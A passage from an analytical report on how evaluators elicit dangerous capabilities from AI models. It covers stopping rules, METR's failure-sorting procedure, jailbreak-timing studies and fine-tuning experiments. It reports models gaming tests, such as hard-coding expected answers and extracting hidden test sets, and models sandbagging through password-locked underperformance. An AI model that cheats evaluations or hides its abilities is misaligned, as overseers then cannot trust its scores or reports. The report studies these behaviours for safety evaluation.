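Evaluators can also stop when new effort brings no new gains. This addresses their main question of how much is left to find. In the invented example, the evaluators cut their allowance for missed ability from 5 points to 2 after two weeks without a gain. That cut may have been too large. Suppose useful ideas arrive at random, one every three weeks on average. Even with plenty of ideas left to find, a team would have about a 51% chance of going two weeks without one. The chance would fall to 5% only for a gap of nine weeks.

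A plateau also applies only to the kind of effort that produced it. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, so a larger token budget was unlikely to help them, but a different scaffold might have. Turtayev and colleagues had better grounds for stopping. After reaching 95%, with only four puzzles left unsolved, they tried a method that explores several lines of action in parallel, and it brought no further gain.

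Testers who would prefer a low score can exploit this rule by stopping after the first quiet week. A safer rule would set a minimum number of skilled person-hours in advance, based on the adversary, and then require testing to continue until a quiet period of a stated length has passed. That period would mean little unless the testers tried different approaches during it.

Some developers use preliminary tests to decide how much effort to spend on further testing. In one policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the developer promises in-depth testing if preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. The quoted passage mentions elicitation only for the in-depth stage. If the preliminary tests do include little or no elicitation, a model that has the ability could fail to show it and never receive the in-depth testing that would have revealed it.

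### What developers disclose

Developers and institutes report their effort in units that are hard to compare. Some give the number of attempts per task. Wei and colleagues list 12 attempts for cyber tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 for the joint British and American government tests of OpenAI's o1. If a model fails a task 12 times in a row, its success rate on that task could still be as high as 22% per attempt, at 95% confidence. After 30 failures, it could still be about 10%. Tests with this many attempts can rule out an ability that shows up often, but not one that a patient attacker could bring out occasionally.

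Later disclosures describe testing effort in terms of people and computing time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red-teaming for advanced cyber and biology capabilities, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The partners commented on real uses of the model, so they don't count as simulated attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 years on a single chip) of automated testing for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra again describes internal and external jailbreak testing, along with new rounds of automated attacks.

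According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, AISI has roughly 100 employees and published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Testing may not have taken six days, because AISI may have had access before the announcement.

The figures of 30 attempts, 200 partners and 700,000 GPU-hours cannot be converted into a common measure of labour and skill. None of them is a count of the person-hours testers spent trying to raise a capability score, the number needed for Clymer's comparison.

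### Why hours to break safeguards do not measure capability

Expert hours serve as a unit of effort in tests of safeguards. UK AISI timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier model took 10 minutes and relied on a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. In 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

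These times measure how hard it is to make a model answer. An expert might need a week to break a weak model with strong safeguards and then get useless advice, while a highly capable model might comply within minutes. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It found almost no correlation between general capability and resistance to attack across the models in one public competition. Capability testers who use a helpful-only model do not have to get past safeguards.

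The hours also come from successful attacks. An argument from red-team effort needs a team that tried and failed, but AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Seven hours is therefore an estimate, based on one case, of how long an attack takes a skilled person. It can support a claim that safeguards will delay or deter some attackers, but not that the underlying model is below a capability threshold.

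Evaluators can use human effort to measure a model's capability by comparing what people and the model achieve. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which humans and AI agents make the same progress on a task. Measuring it requires a curve of the agent's progress against spending and an estimate of how much further progress more human labour would produce. Evaluators could also use the curve to see whether the agent was still improving when the budget ran out.

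## Expert-designed elicitation and the sorting of failures

Hours and attempts measure how hard testers tried, but not whether they tried the right things. An engineer who reads one transcript might fix a bug that would have spoiled a thousand more attempts. Some evaluators therefore have experts design the elicitation and read the failed runs to judge why they failed.

METR's March 2024 guidelines turn this reading into a procedure. METR wanted a score to reflect what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without evaluators doing all of that work first. Evaluators therefore use expert judgement in place of the remaining work. When they decide that a failure has an easy fix, they may score the run as if the failure were already fixed.

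METR also wanted to make it harder for developers to cheat. A developer could adjust its model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is less likely to work when evaluators are actively trying to raise the score.

### METR's procedure

The procedure needs two sets of tasks. Evaluators study the development set and tune the agent on it, then use the test set for the final score. A fix that only works on quirks of the development tasks will do little to raise the test score.

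Evaluators start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. They also give it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason before it acts, run commands and see the results, and work on tasks too long to fit in its context (the text it can take in at once). If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest. The model shouldn't be noticeably worse at these basics than earlier generations of models.

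They then run the agent on the development set, read the failures and sort them into three categories, which METR treats differently.

| Category | Meaning | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix exists and would work on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix or patch every case | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
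| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to improve the agent | Leave as a failure |
| Trade-off | A fix exists for this task but might do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Look for a fix that suits many tasks, or decide to patch | Patch if the evaluators chose to, otherwise leave as a failure |

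METR gives some tests for distinguishing spurious failures from others. If a bad habit causes the failure, an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and the mistake should recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that a little training could probably change. If it overestimates some tasks and underestimates others, it may just be bad at judging difficulty.

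METR's "real" failures include those that a more sophisticated scaffold would prevent, if building that scaffold would take a lot of work or nobody yet knows what it should look like. An attacker with more time or a better idea could still turn some of these runs into successes.

The evaluators repeat the cycle until they have fixed or patched every spurious failure on the development set. They must also have addressed either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the top five causes. This rule prevents evaluators from stopping after an unproductive week without requiring them to keep working on rare faults indefinitely. But METR asks only for a good-faith effort on real failures, so a weak team and a strong team could both satisfy the rule and finish with very different scores.

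METR also lists warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. METR regards a significant fall in the total score after evaluators exclude or repeat runs as evidence of gaming. An outside reviewer can check the sorting of failures by reading the transcripts.

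METR based the categories on which failures had seemed easier to fix in its experience. It had no experimental evidence that failures form three natural groups, or that each group responds to further work as the procedure assumes. This is part of what METR meant by calling its recommendations informed guesses.

### How the sorting sets the allowance

Suppose a model makes 40 runs on a set of intrusion tasks and succeeds in 12, for a score of 30%. An expert reads the 28 failures, judges 8 of them spurious and counts those as successes, which raises the score to 20 out of 40, or 50%. A colleague reads the same transcripts, judges 14 failures spurious and gets 26 out of 40, or 65%.

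The two experts disagree about six runs in which the model gave up with most of its budget unspent. One thinks the model had run out of ideas, while the other thinks it had a bad habit that a reminder in the prompt would fix. METR's lists don't settle the matter, because they class giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure but abandoning an approach too easily as a trade-off.

If the threshold is 60%, the model falls below it by one expert's score and above it by the other's, though neither expert added a margin. Each score already includes an allowance, 20 points in one case and 35 in the other, but someone who sees only the final percentage can't tell how large it was. The evaluators shouldn't add a full allowance for weak elicitation on top, because that would count some of the same missed ability twice. They still need an allowance for real failures that someone later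 learns to fix.

Counting a run as a success is also a strong assumption, because a model that avoids one mistake can go on to make another. METR tested this later in 2024 by running OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 tasks. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as trade-offs, so its guidelines would allow evaluators to count about half of the failures as successes.

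METR then selected ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion its earlier reasoning didn't support. METR rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the run continue, repeating this whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the model got stuck repeating nearly the same action.

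The table applies that rate to the invented example.

| Treatment of spurious failures | 8 spurious | 14 spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 30% | 30% |
| Assume that 4 in 10 would succeed after a fix | 38% | 44% |
| Count all of them as successes | 50% | 65% |

At the 40% rate, both experts would place the model below the threshold. But that rate comes from only ten runs on five tasks, and even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. METR had also chosen a type of mistake that it expected to be among the easiest to fix. Evaluators who are able to should fix the faults and run the tasks again, so that they measure the rate instead of assuming it. Those who can't should probably count all of these failures as successes, since the allowance is meant to avoid an underestimate.

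The GPT-4o results also give some idea of what METR's stopping rule would cover. The annotators found 17 types of mistake, and the five most common accounted for about 74% of the failures. A team that worked only on those five would have left roughly 40 of the 152 failures unaddressed. The most common type, bad reasoning, accounted for 28% and may be much harder to fix than submitting an answer too early, which accounted for 12%.

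### How much the experts added

In its 2024 experiment with GPT-4, where its own scaffolds raised the score from 30% to 38%, METR also measured the gain from OpenAI's post-training. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 with the same simple scaffold on the 195 tasks. The base model, trained only to predict text, solved 5%. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30%. This gain was about as large as the one METR got from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

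This supports METR's insistence on basic elicitation before sorting failures. An evaluator who tested only the base model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do. METR measured an 8-point gain from its own scaffolds, but each score was uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, so the true gain could plausibly have been zero or about twice as large.

METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high. It picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between its agents, and it kept some groups of tasks only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of them. A broader range of tasks might have shown smaller gains. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure may understate what that model could do.

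There were also reasons to expect larger gains. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, which might be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do and so easier to improve. METR also had limited access for fine-tuning and left some techniques untried. These limits mostly affect METR's own gain of 8 points, which is the figure an evaluator would want when setting an allowance for a released model, so it would be unwise to treat it as an upper limit.

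Expert choices can also lower a score. METR ran the same model in agents based on AutoGPT and LangChain, two popular open-source projects, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple scaffold. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily damage performance by accident. If an evaluator had used only one of those agents, some of the failures would have looked like limits of the model.

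The closest later comparison is from November 2025, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for coding. With its usual scaffold, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate. METR also tried Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and a simple scaffold that automatically condenses the model's history when it grows too long. Neither appeared to improve the result, and with Codex the estimated horizon was under an hour. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work. METR also couldn't run all three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

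This agrees with the 2024 finding that a new scaffold doesn't necessarily bring a large gain. But METR compared ready-made scaffolds and didn't measure what months of further work on one of them would add, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much a determined team might gain.

METR re-sorted some of the failures and found seven tasks that were unfair to the model, because their instructions were ambiguous or they assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Without those tasks, the horizon rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased, because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. A review of successful runs might have found tasks that were too easy, which would have lowered the estimate. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when someone judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

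### When a second team does better

METR suggested having another team try to improve the result dramatically, to check the evaluators' closing declaration that they know of no easy way to do so. The two best-known comparisons offer similar evidence, though they were not planned as checks of this kind.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 on four tasks from RE-Bench, METR's collection of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 meant that the model had done no better than the solution it started with, and a score of 1 matched an expert's solution. The system card Anthropic published with the model gave an average score of 0.24.

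Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compared this with results for the previous model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Stein-Perlman, that model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR had tested it earlier on the same four tasks. Changing testers therefore made about ten times as much difference to the score as changing from the old model to the new one. Anthropic's system card shows the older model's result only in a chart, so both figures come from Stein-Perlman's account.

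Anthropic had already said in the system card that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce in a later release. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but accepts that there might be a good reason. The two explanations overlap because METR's guidelines count infrastructure bugs as spurious failures. But the teams may also have allowed different amounts of time or numbers of attempts, in which case part of the gap would come from differences in the test itself.

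For the tests of autonomous abilities that included RE-Bench, Anthropic's testers had read failed runs, written prompts to address the causes, and experimented with self-reflection and external memory. METR recommends much the same work for a development set. If Stein-Perlman's figures are right, a team can do all of this and still reach less than half of another team's score. The higher score was only about halfway to the expert's, so Anthropic could still be right that the model fell well short of human performance, but a narrow safety margin based on the score of 0.21 could not be right.

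The other comparison, which Barnett and Thiergart cite, is the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 100%. Meta, which wrote the benchmark, had tested a range of language models and concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their current state. OpenAI made GPT-4 Turbo, so the case doesn't show that Meta underestimated its own model.

The better result came from Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's security research team. They thought Meta's set-up was unrealistically hard. Meta's prompt gave the model the full source code of a program and asked for a single input that would break it, with no room for the model to write out its reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Their system checked each answer automatically and could explore several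 lines of attack, each with up to 16 steps.

They also reran Meta's original prompt, which helps separate the effect of their design from the effect of extra attempts. The table gives average scores for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tasks, where a model could earn partial credit.

| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Zero's system | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

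Meta's prompt produced only partial successes, and Glazunov and Brand expected its scores to level off at around 0.5 however many attempts they allowed. An evaluator who relied on repeated attempts might never have learned that the model could solve every task.

Some of the remaining failures occurred simply because the prompt didn't say that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. Meta's prompt omitted this, and Glazunov and Brand also left it out at first. When they added a sentence explaining the requirement, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts. Under METR's guidelines, these failures would probably count as spurious because the instructions were unclear about what the task required.

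Glazunov and Brand also had to correct their own results downward. On a harder set of tasks, their system raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.76 with 20 attempts, compared with 0.16 in Meta's paper. They then noticed that some of the programs had an easy flaw that Meta hadn't intended. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55, still far above Meta's figure.

Despite these gains, Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to professional security researchers. Meta's broad conclusion may therefore have been right at the time. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities but argues that Meta's tests gave the company no good reason to say so.

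These examples show that one team's honest best effort is weak evidence of how much ability remains to be found. Stein-Perlman describes them as cherry-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often a second team would find a gap this large.

### Successes that need sorting

A run can also succeed for the wrong reason. METR's 2024 guidelines mention software bugs that give wrong answers high scores, and models that have memorised a solution. METR set a stricter standard for correcting these successes than for correcting spurious failures, because a developer that wanted a low score could dismiss inconvenient successes. It recommended changing and rerunning a task only if the code had a clear bug or if a new trial with people showed that the task had become much easier.

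As models became more capable, they began to create such successes by cheating. These runs can be hard to score. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to speed up a program for training a neural network. It made the program seven times faster, compared with four times for the human reference solution, and all the tests still passed. It then made further changes that broke some of the tests, and hard-coded the expected answers so that those tests would appear to pass. The final version was about four times slower than the original program.

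Someone who scored the final version would record a failure, which would be right if the question was whether the model could be trusted to finish the job. But the run also contained an honest result better than the human's. A capability test should credit the model for that result, because a user could have stopped the run earlier.

How METR scored cheating had a modest effect on its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff read them and confirmed 14 as cheating. METR counted those 14 as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out the seven flawed tasks as well would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR judged that even the highest figure was far from concerning.

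The same choice had a much larger effect seven months later. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

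METR published three estimates of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives about a day and a half of human work. Counting it as success gives nearly seven working weeks, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to several years of full-time work. METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement of what the model could do.

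The confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty. The interval for the lowest estimate ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates. If the threshold were 50 hours, an evaluator who counted cheating as failure could report that the whole interval was below it, while one who discarded the cheating runs would have an estimate above it.

Each way of scoring a cheating run depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it had followed the rules. Evaluators who count the run as a failure assume that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though it may only have taken a shortcut, while those who count it as a success assume that it could have, though it may have cheated because it was stuck. The cheating might also be evidence of a different skill, since finding and extracting hidden files is useful to a hacker.

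OpenAI's explanation makes the low estimate harder to rely on. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI attributed the model's unwanted behaviour to excessive eagerness to finish tasks and a tendency to interpret instructions too permissively. A little training or a clearer prompt might change these habits, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If the cheating stopped, the model might honestly solve some of the tasks it had cheated on, and its score would rise without any new ability.

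METR's 2024 guidelines suggest a better approach, which is to repair the faulty tasks and rerun them. A loophole that exposes the hidden tests seems to qualify as a clear bug. But repairs take time, and a model that looks for loopholes may find another one.

METR ultimately relied on evidence from outside the test. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

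## Fine-tuning the model to reveal what it can do

An expert who sorts failed runs has to guess how well the model would have done without a bad habit. Evaluators can instead use fine-tuning to try to remove the habit, then measure the result. They can also use it to imitate an attacker who has the model's weights.

### Three levels of training

The least demanding level is to make a helpful-only model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made one from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it was about to publish. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried many responses to unsafe requests and training favoured the ones that complied. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

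In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task done well. The task can be the dangerous one or a safe proxy that needs similar skills, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory protocols.

Evaluators can also train the model on the task with reinforcement learning. This removes the need for demonstrations but requires many tasks, a reliable way to score the model's attempts, and far more computing power.

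| Level | Data needed | Labour | Underperformance it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only training | Unsafe requests and a way to reward compliance | Modest, and one model serves many tests | Refusals and a general reluctance to do harm |
| Supervised fine-tuning | From one to several hundred good demonstrations | Experts or a stronger model must produce them | Bad habits and sandbagging on tasks like the examples |
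| Reinforcement learning | Many tasks with reliable scoring | Building the tasks and checking for cheating | Underperformance on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds |

All three require the ability to train the model, which outside evaluators may not have.

Clymer's essay for Redwood Research explains why the lowest-effort level might be enough. A reluctance to do harm probably affects a model's behaviour on many tasks, so including a few dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training should remove it. Sandbagging might be much narrower, though. A model could hold back only on the few tests that matter most, and helpful-only training might not change its behaviour on them.

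When he wrote, Clymer thought that models could barely reason this way, so evaluators could simply prompt a helpful-only model. That shortcut is harder to defend now, because Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about that training.

### When training limits what a model can hide

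If evaluators can't rule out sandbagging, they can train the model on the kind of task they want to test. Clymer's case for this depends on three claims: a model that would underperform on the test would also underperform on the training tasks, the training signal penalises underperformance, and training then removes the underperformance on the test as well as in training. If all three hold, a model that still fails the test after training probably lacks the ability.

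If evaluators have only a few tasks, the training set may not include any on which the model underperforms, so training can't correct the problem. Suppose they have ten dangerous tasks and randomly assign five to training and five to the test. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being left out of training. If it holds back on two, the chance that training includes neither is 22%, and with three, the chance that it includes none is 8%. Narrow sandbagging is therefore harder to train away, though Clymer points out that it may also be easier to notice, because the model would be oddly weak at one thing.

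Evaluators may also make the training tasks unlike the test tasks, because training on near-copies of the test could teach the model the skill being tested. Clymer's example is a test of whether a model can switch to harmful behaviour when it sees the date 2024. Developers could probably train even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, to do that. But the less the two sets of tasks overlap, the easier it is for a model to do its best on one and hold back on the other.

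Supervised fine-tuning has a related weakness. If a model can tell its own text from someone else's, it might imitate the demonstrations faithfully but still hold back when it writes its own answers. One proposed remedy, which Clymer reports, is to mix human and model writing irregularly within each demonstration.

Even when the tasks match, the training signal may be wrong. People can't demonstrate work that is beyond them, and they may not recognise it when a model produces it. They can partly compensate by spending a week on something that takes the model five minutes. But a model's best method may be one that no human would use. On RE-Bench's research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. If evaluators trained such an agent to imitate the experts, it might perform below its full ability.

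Clymer expects training to remove most of the sandbagging it penalises. "Don't hold back" is a simple rule, and models stop refusing after very few examples. Rare sandbagging is harder to remove. If a model deliberately fails 1 training task in 200, correcting this would raise its average score by at most half a percentage point, which is a weak training signal. Yet a single dangerous ability may be enough to put the model over a threshold.

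Training might also be unable to reveal some abilities. For example, a model might be able to learn from a month of experience even though its developers can only train it on much shorter tasks.

Clymer accepts that training need not remove all underperformance if evaluators leave a safety margin for the rest. Evaluators would need to know how much usually remains.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

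Researchers can measure how much ability elicitation methods miss by hiding an ability in a model themselves and seeing how much of it each method recovers. This approach could also help outsiders audit evaluators. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

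On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one contains little information.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below the level the password unlocked, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

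Reinforcement learning was less reliable, because it has nothing to reinforce unless the model sometimes succeeds. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining bugs, but did worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever found a correct solution.

These models were small, and fine-tuning may hide an ability only superficially. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models from the start of training, and these models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

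In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), UK AISI and its collaborators later made the problem harder by having a blue team work out which of five models were sandbagging. A red team had prepared the models so that two of them underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion.

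The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, and it recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model safe to deploy. It then received 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and it judged two correctly.

Of the two sandbagging models, Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The table combines results from the contest with experiments the researchers ran afterwards.

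| Method | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Smaller gains than some harmless models | 8 points on hacking puzzles |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain |
| One demonstration from a different task | 17 points on hacking puzzles after a science example | Almost no gain |
| One demonstration from the same task | More than the password unlocked | 35 points, compared with 13 from the password |

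A single demonstration from the right task recovered everything either model was hiding. The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time before training any model on the hacking puzzles. Oak also shows that training on tasks unlike the test can fail. The model hid an ability in only one subject, and training on other subjects did not recover any of it.

The failure of refusal training is one reason not to rely on a helpful-only model. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that they often used training examples much closer to the test. Another method, adding random noise to the weights, can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of about 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and about 4% where they weren't. Evaluators would struggle to distinguish such a small recovery from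 an ordinary gain.

Later work has made the planted models harder to unlock. Jang and colleagues showed that some specially trained models can resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, though supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples still recovered their abilities quickly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses models whose internal processing and answers both change when the password is missing. Its method draws on a technique that needs no training, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's response. This technique alone recovers part of the hidden ability.

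The good results for supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because such a model might adapt to elicitation attempts. A password-locked model has only learned when to imitate a weaker one. Taylor and colleagues also had too few models to estimate a general success rate, and both sandbagging models in the main contest came from the same original model.

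Even one suitable demonstration can be hard to get. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, but evaluators testing the strongest model have no stronger one to copy. A demonstration from another model may also disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think. For open-ended research, experts may not be able to write an ideal answer. Evaluators would then have to use reinforcement learning, provided they could judge the results.

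### When training teaches the skill

Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so sandbagging can't explain the other 22. Training may have taught Oak something new, or it may have repaired damage from the red team's own fine-tuning. Even with the password, Oak scored 8 points below its original model on one set of reasoning questions.

Models with no hidden abilities also improved. One harmless model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

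A large gain is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. It can still be useful in a capability test, because evaluators who want to avoid underestimating a model don't need to know why its score rose. For the short term, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging, which they found easier than detecting it.

The score after fine-tuning may still overstate what the original model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning on the test's own tasks can likewise supply the ability being tested.

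Evaluators can reply that an adversary could teach the model too. For open-weight models, Wallace and colleagues include training for a dangerous skill among the things a sophisticated attacker might do. The reply is convincing if the adversary has the weights or can use a fine-tuning service, and has the necessary data, skill and money. It doesn't apply to a user who can only write prompts, or to a model acting on its own, unless that model can arrange its own training.

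In the invented example, the model solved 42 of 100 intrusion tasks and the threshold was 60. Suppose the evaluators fine-tune it on similar tasks and it then solves 61. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the model has crossed the threshold even without an added allowance. If users will only be able to prompt it, the evaluators need to know how much of the 19-point gain came from new learning.

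They could get a rough idea by giving the same training to an older model that they trust not to be sandbagging. If that model gained 12 points, about 7 of the 19 would remain unexplained. But models learn at different rates, so this comparison isn't conclusive. The evaluators should publish the scores from before and after training, because they measure different things.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

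The reply that an adversary could do the same training is strongest for models with open weights. Wallace and colleagues studied this case before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and checked whether it reached the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model is at that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

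The researchers imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this adversary using OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods.

For biology, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to use a web browser. They also trained it on public and private biology questions and on laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser. They kept a set of professional-level challenges out of training for the final test.

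They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3.

Training helped considerably in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored about zero because it declined to answer, while the trained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill. It beat o3 on one of the four main biology tests, by one point. In a separate set of tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, its average score was close to o3's and about 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

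Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the challenges, so training had no refusals to remove. The trained model rarely used its browser, and it often failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Its gain on the professional challenges was within the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) put the trained model 3 percentage points below o3. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

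The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that chose among several possible actions at each step, but neither added more than four points. To estimate what repeated attempts might achieve, they fitted this formula to the professional challenges:

percentage solved after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve everything,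 which may be too pessimistic, as the earlier puzzle study suggests.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also argued that the release was unlikely to advance open models' biological abilities significantly, because on most tests another open model already scored about as well. The researchers probably underestimated the other open models, because they hadn't fine-tuned them or given them the same tools. That would make gpt-oss look more advanced by comparison, which would weaken OpenAI's argument.

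### How much margin the study left

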